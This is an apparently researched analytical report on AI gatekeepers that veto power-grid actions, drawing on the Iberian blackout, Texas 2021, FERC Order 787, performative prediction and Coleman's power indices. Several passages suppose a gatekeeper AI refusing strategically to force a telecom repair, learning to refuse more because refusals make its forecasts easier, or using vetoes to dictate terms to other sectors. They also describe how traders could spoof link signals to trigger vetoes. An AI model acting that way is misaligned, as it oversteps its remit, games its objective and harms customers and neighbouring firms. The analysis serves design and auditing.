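Plants' schedules are one market variable that does pass the relevance test here, because changing them can quickly change the plants' output and therefore the voltage. A gatekeeper on the Spanish grid would need to model when schedules change and how fast plants follow them, but not who profits.

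#### What telecom failure caused and what it suffered

The panel's simplified diagram of causes, as presented by ENTSO-E, contains no telecom failure. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the final report's finding that the key phenomenon was "the non-effectiveness of voltage control within the Spanish power system". The blackout disrupted telecom networks, which then affected the recovery.

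Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal readings from phones to trace the loss of mobile service in Portugal. Normally fewer than 0.1% of mobile users have no service. Two hours after the power failed, the share was over 10%, and it peaked at more than a third that evening as batteries and generators ran out. The peak was over 90% for the operator DIGI, almost 70% for Vodafone, nearly 30% for NOS and just over 16% for MEO. Kehoe attributes the differences largely to the amount and distribution of each operator's backup power. DIGI's failure lasted more than a day, and he thinks this also points to a fault in the core of its network.

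Other parts of the system held up better. Traffic measured at four internet exchange points fell by between 33% and 70%, according to the Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out*, but the routers and data centres behind them kept working. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reported the telecom regulator's finding that Portugal's emergency number was hard to reach from fixed lines but still worked wherever at least one mobile network did.

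Telecom failures then slowed the return of power. Voice systems failed at distribution companies and power plants, according to Power Magazine, but transmission grid operators' systems kept working. The panel recommended that grid operators and key plants have at least 24 hours of voice and data communication that does not depend on public networks. Portugal's grid took nearly 12 hours to restore and Spain's transmission system more than 15, longer than a base station's batteries last. Generators can help, but one telecom operator quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* had trouble refuelling them and had to turn to the civil protection authorities.

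A designer should therefore run the relevance test separately for normal operation and for restoration. An engineer's ability to phone a power plant may not change any verdict during normal operation, but it could determine whether anyone can safely reconnect a district after a blackout.

### Errors in what the model does include

A model can include a variable but have the wrong value for it. *TwinGridShield*, which proposes a gate for AI agents' grid actions, tests this on a simulated grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, plants and customers connect. The experiment counted how many unsafe actions the checker let through when the simulated grid diverged from the checker's unchanged model.

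| Size of the error | Real line ratings below the modelled ones | Loads above or below the measured ones, at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.2% of unsafe actions let through | 1.9% |
| 10% | 16.9% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 5.6% |

For loads, the percentage is the largest error at any one bus. Load errors in different places partly cancelled out, because the checker overestimated some loads and underestimated others. It overestimated the rating of every line, so those errors did not cancel out. The checker never rejected a safe action in these trials, so all of its mistakes were approvals of unsafe actions.

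The exact percentages should not be applied to a real grid, because the experiment used invented line ratings and a simplified power-flow calculation that leaves out voltage. Without voltage, neither the checker nor the simulated grid could have produced a collapse like the Iberian one. The difference between random and one-sided errors is more likely to hold elsewhere.

Wrong outside information can produce a one-sided error. If the gatekeeper on the small grid treats the backup link as working when it is down, it uses a limit of 900 MW for a line whose true limit is 600 MW, a third lower. This error affects only one line, whereas the experiment reduced every line's limit, but it is larger than any the experiment tried. It can occur even when the gatekeeper's information about the line itself is correct.

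### Three ways to represent a neighbour

Once a variable passes the relevance test, the designer must choose how to represent it. Suppose the controller proposes 900 MW for the next hour. The backup link is working now but might fail during the hour, and South's £120 plants need half an hour to start.

A fixed input is a single value the gatekeeper takes as given, such as the latest status of the link. Since the link is working, the gatekeeper allows 900 MW. If the link fails ten minutes later, the flow may stay above its new limit for half an hour while the £120 plants start.

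With a range of worst cases, the gatekeeper allows only what would be safe under every condition it cannot rule out. The link might fail, so the gatekeeper allows only 600 MW. The telecom company could narrow the range by promising to keep the link running for the hour (an assume-guarantee contract), and the limit would return to 900 MW.

A model of behaviour estimates how likely the link is to fail, based on factors such as the weather, planned maintenance and past faults. Suppose the specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour that the link fails while the flow is above 600 MW. If the estimated chance of failure per hour is 1 in 50,000 on a calm evening and 1 in 2,000 in a storm, the gatekeeper allows 900 MW in calm weather and 600 MW in a storm.

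| Representation | Calm evening | Stormy evening | Data needed from the telecom company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed input | 900 MW | 900 MW | Whether the link works now |
| Range of worst cases | 600 MW | 600 MW | None, unless it makes a promise |
| Model of behaviour | 900 MW | 600 MW | Fault history, maintenance plans, repair times |

Using the cautious worst-case range costs money, because holding the flow at 600 MW replaces 300 MW of northern power at £40/MWh with 100 MW at £60/MWh and 200 MW at £120/MWh. If those prices match the plants' costs, this adds £18,000 an hour to the cost of supplying South. For two such hours a day, the added cost would exceed £13 million a year.

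The model of behaviour avoids much of that work, but its errors can be hard to notice. If the true chance of failure on a calm evening were 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 50,000, the gatekeeper would breach its specification every time it allowed 900 MW. Failures would still be so rare that engineers might need years of records to discover the mistake.

Somebody could also misuse each representation. With a fixed input, anyone who can falsify the status signal can move the limit, and the owners of South's £120 plants would gain from a false report that the link was down. With a worst-case range, whoever decides which cases count could widen the range to cut imports and justify it as caution, or could demand ever stricter promises from the telecom company. With a model of behaviour, the gatekeeper's operator holds the telecom company's fault records and maintenance plans, which would interest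 that company's competitors.

A model of the neighbour's behaviour creates a further risk if it includes reactions to refusals. A gatekeeper that can predict that three refusals in a row will bring forward a repair could refuse in order to get the repair done sooner. The designer can leave these reactions out of the model for the backup link, because the gatekeeper can judge tonight's flow without knowing how the company will respond to complaints next week.

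The electricity market is harder to leave out of the model. The £60 plants decide when to run partly based on expected prices, and refusing a transfer raises the price in South, so a model that predicts their output has to include some response to the gatekeeper's own verdicts. The worst-case range avoids this, but if the gatekeeper assumes all 700 MW might stay off, it will refuse every schedule that leaves South needing more than 1,400 MW. A commitment to produce 100 MW would remove the need for either the prediction or the worst-case range.

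It makes sense to start with the worst-case range and work out its cost. If that is too high, the designer can look for a promise or a live status signal that would reduce it, along with a way to lower the flow quickly, such as keeping some of the £120 plants ready to start. A detailed model of the neighbour's behaviour is worth its risks only if the cost is still large after those measures.

### An American rule that permits knowledge without authority

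A regulator can let one sector see another's operating data without giving it any power over that sector. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate pipelines and electricity transmission. Its Order 787, *Communication of Operational Information Between Natural Gas Pipelines and Electric Transmission Operators* (2013), does this for gas and electricity.

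The gas and electricity industries depend on each other at short notice. Many gas-fired power plants receive their fuel as they need it, but pipeline operators want customers to book in advance so that there is enough gas in the pipes and in storage. When a grid operator changes which plants run, demand for gas can swing within the day. Pipeline operators find these swings hardest to handle in very cold weather, when demand for gas and electricity rises at the same time, as it did in the Texas crisis of 2021.

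Order 787 allows interstate pipelines and electricity transmission operators to share non-public operating information with each other to promote reliable service or to plan operations. Sharing is voluntary, and the operators decide what is necessary to share. The order gives neither side the right to instruct the other. Its No-Conduit Rule prohibits recipients from passing the information to their own marketing staff or to third parties.

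Some operators had held information back because they feared that sharing it would breach existing laws or tariffs, including FERC's ban on undue discrimination between customers. FERC responded by giving them explicit authority to share it.

Power plant owners generally accepted that operators should talk to each other, but they objected to data about individual plants changing hands without their knowledge. Other companies feared that recipients would misuse commercially sensitive information. FERC's main answer was the No-Conduit Rule, which controls where recipients can send the information. The rule addresses the fear of misuse better than the complaint about secrecy, because it does not require operators to get a plant owner's consent before sharing data.

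Of the 33 parties that commented on the proposal, 30 supported it or did not oppose it. The opponents were an association of public gas utilities, a Michigan energy company and New Jersey's utility regulator. Some supporters wanted changes, but FERC adopted the text as proposed. In 2014, it addressed requests for rehearing in Order 787-A and kept both the permission and the No-Conduit Rule.

The Iberian blackout investigation shows the problems that can arise without a settled arrangement for sharing data. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that the Portuguese and French grid operators supplied their data on time, but that a lack of cooperation from organisations in Spain hindered the conclusions. The expert panel recommended a permanent framework for sharing data, so that legal negotiations would not delay the next inquiry.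 *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), by Spain's competition and markets regulator, CNMC, also calls for grid operators to exchange more information. It adds that it is unclear which body has the authority to update some rules.

A rule for a grid gatekeeper could follow the model of Order 787, letting telecom companies share the status of their links for grid safety but banning its disclosure to traders. It would need a stricter standard for what to share, because FERC leaves that to the operators' judgement, and a gatekeeper's operator might judge that almost anything could be useful. The relevance test would set that standard by requiring evidence that the information can change a verdict.

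The ban would also have to cover software. FERC wrote the No-Conduit Rule with employees and outside companies in mind. If a utility used one AI model both to check grid actions and to advise its trading desk, telecom data could influence trades without any employee passing it on. Separate models with separate data would deal with that.

A visible refusal can also reveal confidential information. When the flow from North drops to 600 MW on a windy evening, an experienced trader may guess that the backup link is down and that South's price is about to reach £120. Keeping the lower limit secret would favour whoever found out first. The grid operator could instead publish the new limit to everyone at once without the reason, which an auditor could still see.

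## Tracing what a blocked grid action does to markets and telecoms

A refused transfer can reveal that a telecom link is down, and it can also change what people pay, how they plan and whether a phone exchange has power. An auditor can trace these effects along five routes, and a single veto may have effects along several of them.

| Route | How a veto reaches the neighbour | Example on the small grid |
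|---|---|---|
| Loss of supply | It changes whose equipment has power | The mobile exchange in V4 stays on |
| Price | It keeps cheaper power from reaching buyers | South's price doubles |
| Anticipation | People learn the veto rule and adapt to it | Plant owners prepare for refusals on windy evenings |
| Conditional permission | A neighbour has to change its conduct before the grid gets an approval | The telecom company has to repair its link sooner |
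| Elimination | It removes so many options that the gatekeeper in effect chooses | Only one flow can pass |

### Loss of supply

When a grid is short of power, some customers have to go without, and a veto can change which ones. In V4, the gatekeeper blocks repairs to a feeder so that a mobile exchange stays on. If the controller had proposed the same disconnection to deal with a shortage, the veto would have moved the outage to another feeder, which might supply a hospital or a gas compressor.

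In the Texas crisis of February 2021, outages of this kind in turn harmed the grid. The official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for over two days in the area run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's main grid operator. That was nearly half of ERCOT's record winter demand. To keep supply and demand in balance, ERCOT ordered up to 20,000 MW of load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died.

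Local grid companies carried out the order under plans that spared critical customers, but most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed had no such protection. Some of them lost power, which reduced the supply of gas to power plants when the grid most needed the plants' output. ERCOT had not anticipated this, and FERC and NERC attribute the oversight to ERCOT not carrying out load shedding itself.

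Load shedding made an existing gas shortage worse. Loss of power accounted for 23.5% of the decline in gas production, but that includes outages caused by the weather, and the inquiry could not work out the share due to load shedding. Freezing and other weather problems accounted for 58%. Of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble getting fuel, 60% had failed or cut output before ERCOT disconnected any customers.

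Two transmission operators in a neighbouring grid area avoided the problem by contacting gas companies during the emergency. They either left the companies' circuits on or checked that the sites had their own generators. To do this, the operators needed information about the gas network but no authority over it.

### Who pays when the flow falls

The effect on price is easiest to calculate if South has its own price and plants offer power at cost. The price then equals the cost of the most expensive plant that South needs. When the gatekeeper keeps the flow at 600 MW instead of 900 MW, each hour changes as follows:

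| | 900 MW | 600 MW | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the £60 plants | 600 MW | 700 MW | +100 MW |
| Output of the £120 plants | 0 MW | 200 MW | +200 MW |
| Price in South, per MWh | £60 | £120 | +£60 |
| South's payments | £90,000 | £180,000 | +£90,000 |
| Cost of producing the power | £72,000 | £90,000 | +£18,000 |
| Profit of the £60 plants | £0 | £42,000 | +£42,000 |
| Congestion income | £18,000 | £48,000 | +£30,000 |

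Congestion income comes from buying power in North at £40 and selling it in South at the higher price. It goes to whoever owns the line or the rights to use it.

South's buyers pay £90,000 more, but only £18,000 of that covers the extra cost of running more expensive plants. The other £72,000 goes to the owners of the £60 plants and the recipients of congestion income. The £120 plants sell more power but only cover their costs. Northern generators sell 300 MW less, but they were making no profit on it at £40.

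If the company that runs the gatekeeper also keeps the congestion income, it earns an extra £30,000 for every hour the gatekeeper refuses the action. An auditor should find out where that money goes before reviewing individual vetoes. A regulator could remove this incentive to refuse by requiring the company to pass the income on to customers.

Most of the extra cost to buyers comes when the flow drops below 800 MW, because South then needs the £120 plants and the price doubles. Reducing the flow from 900 MW to 800 MW adds £2,000 an hour to production costs but leaves the price at £60. Suppose the line's limit were 810 MW and the gatekeeper kept a 2% safety margin, like the one in Malik's second shield. That 16 MW margin would reduce the flow to about 794 MW, and South's buyers would pay an extra £90,000 an hour.

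The bill also depends on market rules. Suppose there were a single national price of £40, and the grid operator paid southern plants only their costs to increase output. Customers would then pay £72,000 an hour at 900 MW and £90,000 at 600 MW, so the same refusal would cost them £18,000 an hour, and nobody would make a windfall.

Every figure in the table is the same for V1 and V3, so we can't judge whether a veto was proper from the size of its effect. Knowing who gains isn't enough either. Suppose the trading firm in V3 bought 500 MW in advance at £100. It loses £20,000 an hour when the price is £60 and makes £10,000 an hour when the price is £120. If the link were down that evening, V1 would benefit the firm just as V3 does, without the gatekeeper knowing the firm existed.

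### Who raised the price in Texas

The Texas crisis also involved a dispute about prices, in which the grid operator, ERCOT, and its regulator played different roles. Texas pays generators only for the energy they produce, so it relies on high prices to attract supply during a shortage. A formula on ERCOT's computers raises the wholesale price as spare capacity shrinks, up to a cap that was then $9,000/MWh.

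On 15 February the price at times fell to about $1,200, even though ERCOT was disconnecting customers. According to the Supreme Court of Texas in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC*, ERCOT had to hold some energy in reserve to keep the system stable, and it believed that these reserves made the formula set the price as if load shedding had ended. If so, a reliability measure had accidentally lowered the price.

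ERCOT notified its regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which met that evening and ordered ERCOT to make prices reflect the load shedding. The next day, the commission withdrew its instruction to also correct past prices. ERCOT complied by manually entering a value into the formula, which raised the price to $9,000.

ERCOT ended the load shedding at 23:55 on 17 February but kept the price at the cap until the morning of 19 February. Potomac Economics (2021), the market's independent monitor, argued that the Commission's order had required the intervention to stop when the load shedding did. On that view, the acts divide like this:

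| Act | Who decided | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | ERCOT | Local grid companies |
| $9,000 price during load shedding | The Commission | ERCOT |
| $9,000 price for about 33 more hours | ERCOT | ERCOT |

The monitor estimated that energy was overpriced by $16 billion during the extra hours. Correcting this and the overpricing of reserves would have changed ERCOT's settlements with market participants by only $5.1 billion, because many suppliers owned power plants or had already fixed their prices by contract. An auditor of the small grid would need to make the same adjustment. If South's buyers had fixed the price of 1,000 MW of their 1,500 MW, V1 would cost them £30,000 an hour instead of £90,000, and the sellers of those contracts might bear some of the other £60,000.

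The courts disagreed about whether the Commission could raise the price. In 2023 an appeals court held that the Commission had exceeded its authority, because state law favors competition over regulation. The law firm McGuireWoods quotes the court's finding that the Commission had "eliminat[ed] competition entirely". The Supreme Court of Texas reversed that decision in June 2024. It held that the statute allowed the Commission to make rules for reliability and that competitive pricing sometimes had to yield to that goal. It declined to decide whether the price increase had been necessary, and it did not rule on the monitor's complaint about the extra hours.

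People harmed by the crisis have had little success in court. HPPR's *Texas Supreme Court ends lawsuits against power generators over 2021 winter storm* (2026) reports that the court ended five appeals on behalf of tens of thousands of residents and small businesses. In 2023, the same court ruled that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which shields it from such suits.

Gas costs took even longer to settle. In July 2026, a judge ordered San Antonio's municipal utility to pay two gas suppliers nearly $400 million for fuel it bought during the storm, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge rules against CPS Energy* (2026).

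A grid gatekeeper's position would be closer to ERCOT's than to the Commission's. The gatekeeper could not order a price, but in a market with a scarcity pricing formula, a veto that reduced spare capacity could raise the price automatically.

### When others learn the rule

People who regularly deal with a gatekeeper will learn when it refuses. If the backup link tends to fail on windy evenings, the owners of South's £120 plants may prepare them in advance, and sellers may charge more for contracts covering those evenings. The veto rule then affects the market even when the gatekeeper approves 900 MW.

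Machine-learning researchers study such reactions as performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for predictions that influence the outcomes they aim to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning minimizes a model's average error on a fixed distribution of data, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on a model with settings θ. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, so that retraining on those data would not change it. It is performatively optimal if its error is the smallest possible when each model is measured on the data it would itself produce.

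They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Part of the bias, μ, is natural, and the prediction itself adds ε times the predicted bias, θ. The true bias is therefore μ + εθ, and the two solutions are:

Stable prediction: θ = μ / (1 − ε)

Optimal prediction: θ = μ / (1 − 2ε)

If μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, repeated retraining moves the prediction from 0.2 to 0.22 and then towards a stable value of about 0.222, where it matches the coin's true bias. The optimal prediction is 0.25, which overstates the resulting bias of 0.225. It is optimal because a higher prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

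The same incentive could arise on a grid. When the flow is 600 MW, South needs all 700 MW from its £60 plants, so their output is easy to forecast. At 900 MW, the plants' owners have more choice, so it is harder to forecast. A gatekeeper trained to minimise its forecasting errors, including on evenings when it refuses a transfer, could learn to refuse more often because refusals make the plants more predictable. To avoid this, the designer can aim for a stable forecast and give the gatekeeper no credit for errors that its own refusals prevent.

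Sometimes no forecast can match the outcome it brings about. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes such cases as self-defeating prophecies. Suppose the controller responds to the refusal in V2 by starting 200 MW of the £120 plants as insurance. The price rises to £120 immediately, so the owners of the £60 plants run them instead of saving their fuel for later, and the gatekeeper's forecast turns out wrong. If engineers retrain the gatekeeper on that evening's data, it may approve the original schedule next time, and the owners will then hold back, which makes the new forecast wrong too.

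Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down if the measure of error is well behaved and small changes to the model change people's reactions only slightly. The second condition is doubtful for a veto, because a slightly different forecast can turn an approval into a refusal and double South's price. Variation in weather and demand might smooth out the average reaction, but an engineer would have to check that. Traders also respond to one another, but *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) points out that this literature has typically treated the people it predicts as independent.

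### How a neighbour can trigger a veto

Someone who knows the rule can also try to cause a refusal. A company that owned all the £60 plants would gain £42,000 for each hour the flow stayed at 600 MW, or £168,000 over a four-hour evening. A trader who had bought 500 MW for that evening at £60 would gain £30,000 an hour. Either could profit by making the backup link appear to be down.

How hard this is depends on technical details such as how long the gatekeeper waits before treating the link as down. If it acts after one lost message, anyone able to interfere with a single message can cut the flow. If it waits for ten minutes of silence, the attacker has to block the link for longer and is more likely to leave evidence, but after a real failure the line could carry 900 MW without backup protection for up to ten minutes.

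Companies can also manipulate the gatekeeper with true statements. In V2, the owners of the £60 plants could truthfully emphasise how little fuel they have, wait for the gatekeeper to refuse the schedule, and then run at the higher price. Researchers call it strategic classification when people adapt to a decision rule to gain an advantage, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction. Some adaptation is harmless or even useful, such as keeping extra staff at a plant on evenings when refusals are likely.

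A telecom company can exploit a veto without trading in electricity. South's buyers lose £90,000 for every hour the link is down, so a company that knows this could refuse to repair it until it is paid far more than the repair costs. The company's bargaining position gets stronger the more strictly the gatekeeper requires a working link.

Penalties have to reflect these gains. If the company that owns the £60 plants has a one in ten chance of getting caught each evening, a fine has to exceed £1.68 million to outweigh a profit of £168,000. Sabotage may also be hard to prove, because a message lost that way can look the same in the gatekeeper's log as one lost to bad weather.

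### When approval depends on a neighbour's conduct

The telecom company has bargaining power because the gatekeeper's veto makes approval depend on what the company does. That dependence can also put pressure on the company. Suppose the gatekeeper will approve 900 MW only after the company promises to repair any fault within two hours. The company can refuse, but then every electricity buyer in South has a reason to complain about the company.

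Such a condition may be worthwhile overall and still unfair. If each refusal lasts two hours, two evenings of refusals add £72,000 to the cost of producing power, which is more than a permanent repair would cost if its price were £50,000. But the telecom company pays for the repair, while the electricity sector gets the savings. South's buyers would save £180,000 in a single evening, so they could afford to pay for the repair, but a veto provides no way to arrange this.

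Texas adopted a condition of this kind after the 2021 crisis. FERC and NERC describe a state law that required regulators to write rules for designating gas facilities as critical, which would give those facilities priority for electricity in an emergency. Only facilities prepared to operate in severe weather could qualify, which gave gas companies a reason to protect their equipment against the cold. The condition makes sense because reserving power for a gas well is less useful if the well will freeze anyway.

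In Texas, the legislature set the condition and told the electricity and gas regulators to work out the rules together. A gatekeeper could impose much the same condition by refusing every disconnection that affected a weather-ready gas site and approving those that affected other sites. Gas companies would then face the same pressure without any legislature having voted for it. An auditor should therefore look for conditions in the pattern of the gatekeeper's verdicts as well as in the written rules.

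### When few options remain

A gatekeeper that can only refuse proposals can still, in effect, choose the flow. For example, it could reject 900 MW, 800 MW and 700 MW and then accept 600 MW. It can do this without blocking every other flow. If the controller always proposes the cheapest flow that might pass, it will end up at whatever limit the gatekeeper applies. The number of options left open is therefore a poor measure of how much choice the controller has.

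Political scientists have studied a similar problem in voting. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed the power of an agenda setter, an official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending returns to a predetermined level called the reversion point.

In a simple version, the deciding voter wants a budget of v and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If the reversion point q is below v, the largest budget the voter will accept is 2v − q. A voter who wants $10 million will accept up to $16 million if the reversion point is $4 million, but only up to $11 million if it is $9 million. The official can get a larger budget when rejection would leave the voter further below v.

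A gatekeeper is like the voters in a ballot on an official's proposal, since it can veto proposals but not make them. It can still gain an agenda setter's power if it keeps refusing until the controller proposes what it will accept. How much it can influence the controller's proposals depends on the fallback, the action that takes effect if it refuses everything.

Suppose the fallback on the small grid is to send no power from North. South would be 300 MW short, so a controller trying to avoid a shortage would accept any flow of at least 300 MW. If the gatekeeper allowed only 300 MW, South would need all its own plants, and production would cost £42,000 an hour more than at 900 MW. If the fallback is instead to send 600 MW, which is safe whether or not the backup link works, the controller has no reason to accept 300 MW. Refusals can then add at most £18,000 an hour to the cost of production.

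Oregon's school budgets provide evidence that a better fallback limits this power. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its proposed levy often had to fall back on very low spending or none at all. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening low spending. School elections differ greatly from power dispatch, but the arithmetic of the small grid supports the same conclusion. A designer can reduce the gatekeeper's power over the outcome by improving the fallback, without changing the veto.

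### Choosing a baseline

The same veto can look harmful or harmless depending on the baseline, the case that the auditor compares it with.

Doing nothing is a poor baseline on a grid that needs constant action. Suppose South needs 1,200 MW in the afternoon and gets half from North and half from its £60 plants. If it needs 1,500 MW by evening and nobody changes the schedule, South is 300 MW short. Against that baseline, V1 and V3 both look like improvements, because the £120 plants start up after each veto and prevent a shortage. The comparison doesn't show the extra £90,000 an hour.

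In Texas, according to FERC and NERC, ERCOT's operators at one point had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting automatically. Losing that generation could have blacked out the whole ERCOT grid. If a gatekeeper had blocked load shedding to keep gas facilities powered, it would have risked cutting them off along with everyone else.

Current human practice is a better baseline. If human operators already reduce the flow to 600 MW when the backup link fails, V1 changes nothing. They would not reduce it to save a trading firm from bankruptcy, so V3 costs South's buyers £90,000 an hour. This baseline separates the two vetoes because it reflects operators' existing judgement about which reasons for reducing the flow are acceptable. But it can hide a bad veto. If operators have no live data about the link and keep the flow at 600 MW every evening to be safe, even V3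 appears to have no effect.

The third baseline is an otherwise identical gatekeeper without access to the neighbour's data. For V1, it lacks the state of the telecom link, so the result depends on what it assumes about the link. For V3, it lacks the trading firm's finances, but these don't affect whether the line is safe, so it approves 900 MW regardless of what it assumes.

| Baseline | Effect of V1 on South's buyers | Effect of V3 on South's buyers |
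|---|---|---|
| No action | Avoids a 300 MW shortage | Avoids a 300 MW shortage |
| Human operators who know the state of the link | None | £90,000 more an hour |
| Human operators who always allow 600 MW | None | None |
| Gatekeeper without the neighbour's data, assuming the best | £90,000 more an hour | £90,000 more an hour |
| Gatekeeper without the neighbour's data, assuming the worst | None | £90,000 more an hour |

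An auditor should compare the gatekeeper with both human practice and the same gatekeeper without the neighbour's data. The first comparison shows what customers and neighbours will notice when the gatekeeper arrives. The second shows what the outside information changes, and it exposes V3 even where human operators have been too cautious. The auditor should also fix the assumptions in advance, because anyone who chooses them after a disputed veto can pick ones that make the veto appear to have had no effect.

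Neither baseline fully captures how traders anticipate the gatekeeper. Prices from before the gatekeeper was introduced reflect traders who had not yet adapted to it, and replaying one evening in a simulator leaves traders' habits unchanged. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses part of this problem by trying to detect when a model's own predictions have changed its data.

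The operator could run a more direct test where the rules permit two safe settings, such as treating a line as full at 98% or 100% of its rating. It could announce one setting at a time, each for a month, and repeat both in random order so that weather and fuel prices tend to average out. Differences in bids would show how traders adapt to the rule, though traders might need more than a month to adapt.

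## Deciding whether a veto amounts to control of another sector

De facto control means power to determine another body's important decisions without formal authority over it. A gatekeeper's refusals can change prices, repair plans and bids, but that alone doesn't amount to control of the electricity market, since a storm can change them too. People can reasonably disagree about whether a veto over grid actions ever gives a gatekeeper de facto control. Competition lawyers, telecom regulators and political theorists have dealt with similar disagreements about companies and voters.

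### Two views of a veto

On what I'll call the freedom view, a veto over grid actions leaves the neighbouring sector free. When the gatekeeper blocks 900 MW because the backup link is down (V1), it removes an option from the AI controller, but the telecom company can still repair the link today, next month or never. *Essays in Power, Freedom, and Success* defines power as the ability to force an outcome, and freedom as being unprevented from doing or having something. By those definitions, the gatekeeper has no power over the repair and the company keeps its freedom.

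A building inspector who rejects plans without a fire escape doesn't run the developer's business, even though the developer will probably add one. If that kind of pressure counted as control, a safety authority would control every business whose plans it refused.

According to the opposing leverage view, anyone who can withhold what a sector needs can dictate terms to it. Suppose the feeder repairs in V4 went ahead after all and are now finished. The controller proposes reconnecting the feeder, and the mobile exchange's batteries are nearly flat. The gatekeeper could refuse until the telecom company agreed to replace its backup link. Although the gatekeeper would be blocking only a grid action, the company would act much as if it had been ordered to replace the link.

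The strength of this pressure depends on what else the company could do. Let D be the cost of its best alternative if the refusal stands, p the probability that the refusal does stand, and c the cost of meeting the condition. A company that cares only about money will accept the condition if

c < pD

If it can hire a generator for £2,000 a day and expects the dispute to last five days, D is £10,000. If it could not appeal, it would accept any condition that cost less than that. If a quick appeal would overturn half of such refusals, it would accept only conditions that cost less than £5,000. If no generator were available, D would include all its lost business in the district, and it might accept almost anything.

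The freedom view therefore assumes that D is small, or that nothing the neighbour does will change the verdict. The inspector seems harmless because the developer can appeal or build elsewhere, and because the same rule applies to everyone. The leverage view assumes that the neighbour badly needs the approval, that the refuser can hold out, and that refusals depend on what the neighbour offers. This view describes the refusal to reconnect the exchange well, but it describes a single refusal like V1 poorly, because a gatekeeper that checks a flow against a fixed limit can't bargain.

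### Coleman's measures of power

In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures of the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. He treated a decision as a vote in which each party either supports an action or doesn't. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, explains that the model counts every combination of votes equally because each party has the right to vote either way. The model doesn't predict how they will vote.

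A party has a "swing" if the action passes with its support and fails without it. If w is the number of combinations in which the action passes and h is the number of swings a party has, then:

Power to prevent = h / w

Power to initiate = h / (2ⁿ − w)

A party's power to prevent is the share of successful combinations that would fail if it withdrew. Its power to initiate is the share of failed combinations that would succeed if it joined.

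Suppose a grid action needs the gatekeeper's approval and the support of either an AI dispatcher or a human operator. There are eight combinations:

| Who supports the action | Result | Who could change the result alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Fails | Nobody |
| Gatekeeper | Fails | Dispatcher or operator |
| Dispatcher | Fails | Gatekeeper |
| Operator | Fails | Gatekeeper |
| Dispatcher and operator | Fails | Gatekeeper |
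| Gatekeeper and dispatcher | Passes | Gatekeeper or dispatcher |
| Gatekeeper and operator | Passes | Gatekeeper or operator |
| All three | Passes | Gatekeeper |

The gatekeeper could prevent all three successes and turn three of the five failures into successes, so it scores 1 on prevention and 0.6 on initiation. The dispatcher could prevent one success and turn one failure into a success, so it scores 1/3 and 0.2. The operator has the same scores as the dispatcher.

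The prevention score makes sense, because nothing happens without the gatekeeper's approval. Leech points out that a party with a score of 1 is not necessarily a dictator, since it may have little power to initiate action. His example is the United States at the International Monetary Fund, where the voting system guarantees it a veto over certain important decisions.

The initiation score is misleading because Coleman's model has no proposal stage, so it counts a late approval as initiative. In each failure that the gatekeeper could reverse by approving, the dispatcher or the operator already supports the action, so somebody else has started it. The dispatcher can propose actions and the gatekeeper can't, yet the dispatcher scores lower because of a case that would never occur, in which the gatekeeper has approved an action that nobody proposed. If we count only parties that can make proposals,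 the gatekeeper's power to initiate is zero. A gatekeeper that also picks substitute actions, like Malik's shield, would have some power to initiate.

The prevention score is still useful for comparing designs. If the human operator could act alone and only the AI dispatcher needed the gatekeeper's approval, five of the eight combinations would pass. The gatekeeper's score would fall from 1 to 0.2, because it could block only one of those five, the one in which the dispatcher supports the action and the operator doesn't.

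If the action in the original design also needs a telecom company to keep a link working, we can treat that as a fourth vote. Only 3 of the 16 combinations then pass, and the telecom company scores 1 on prevention, just like the gatekeeper. Making approval depend on the link has given the company a veto over the grid. Each added veto also makes it harder to act. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, an earlier version of the work, found that the original structure of the UN Security Council nearly immobilised it.

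These scores measure power over a grid action, so an auditor can't use them to tell whether the gatekeeper controls the telecom company. They are also the same whether the gatekeeper refuses every evening or once in ten years. The auditor has to look at the company's own decisions to find out whether the gatekeeper controls it.

### Vetoes in European merger law

Companies must get the European Commission's approval for large mergers and takeovers, so the Commission has had to define when one company controls another. Its *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008) defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a business. The possibility has to be real, but nobody has to show that the holder has used it or will.

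A veto can be enough. If a single shareholder can block strategic decisions but can't impose its own, the Commission calls this negative sole control, because the shareholder can cause a deadlock. Where several shareholders hold such vetoes, they control the business jointly. Much depends on what the veto covers:

| Decision the shareholder can block | How the Commission usually treats the veto |
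|---|---|
| Budget, detailed business plan, senior appointments | Control |
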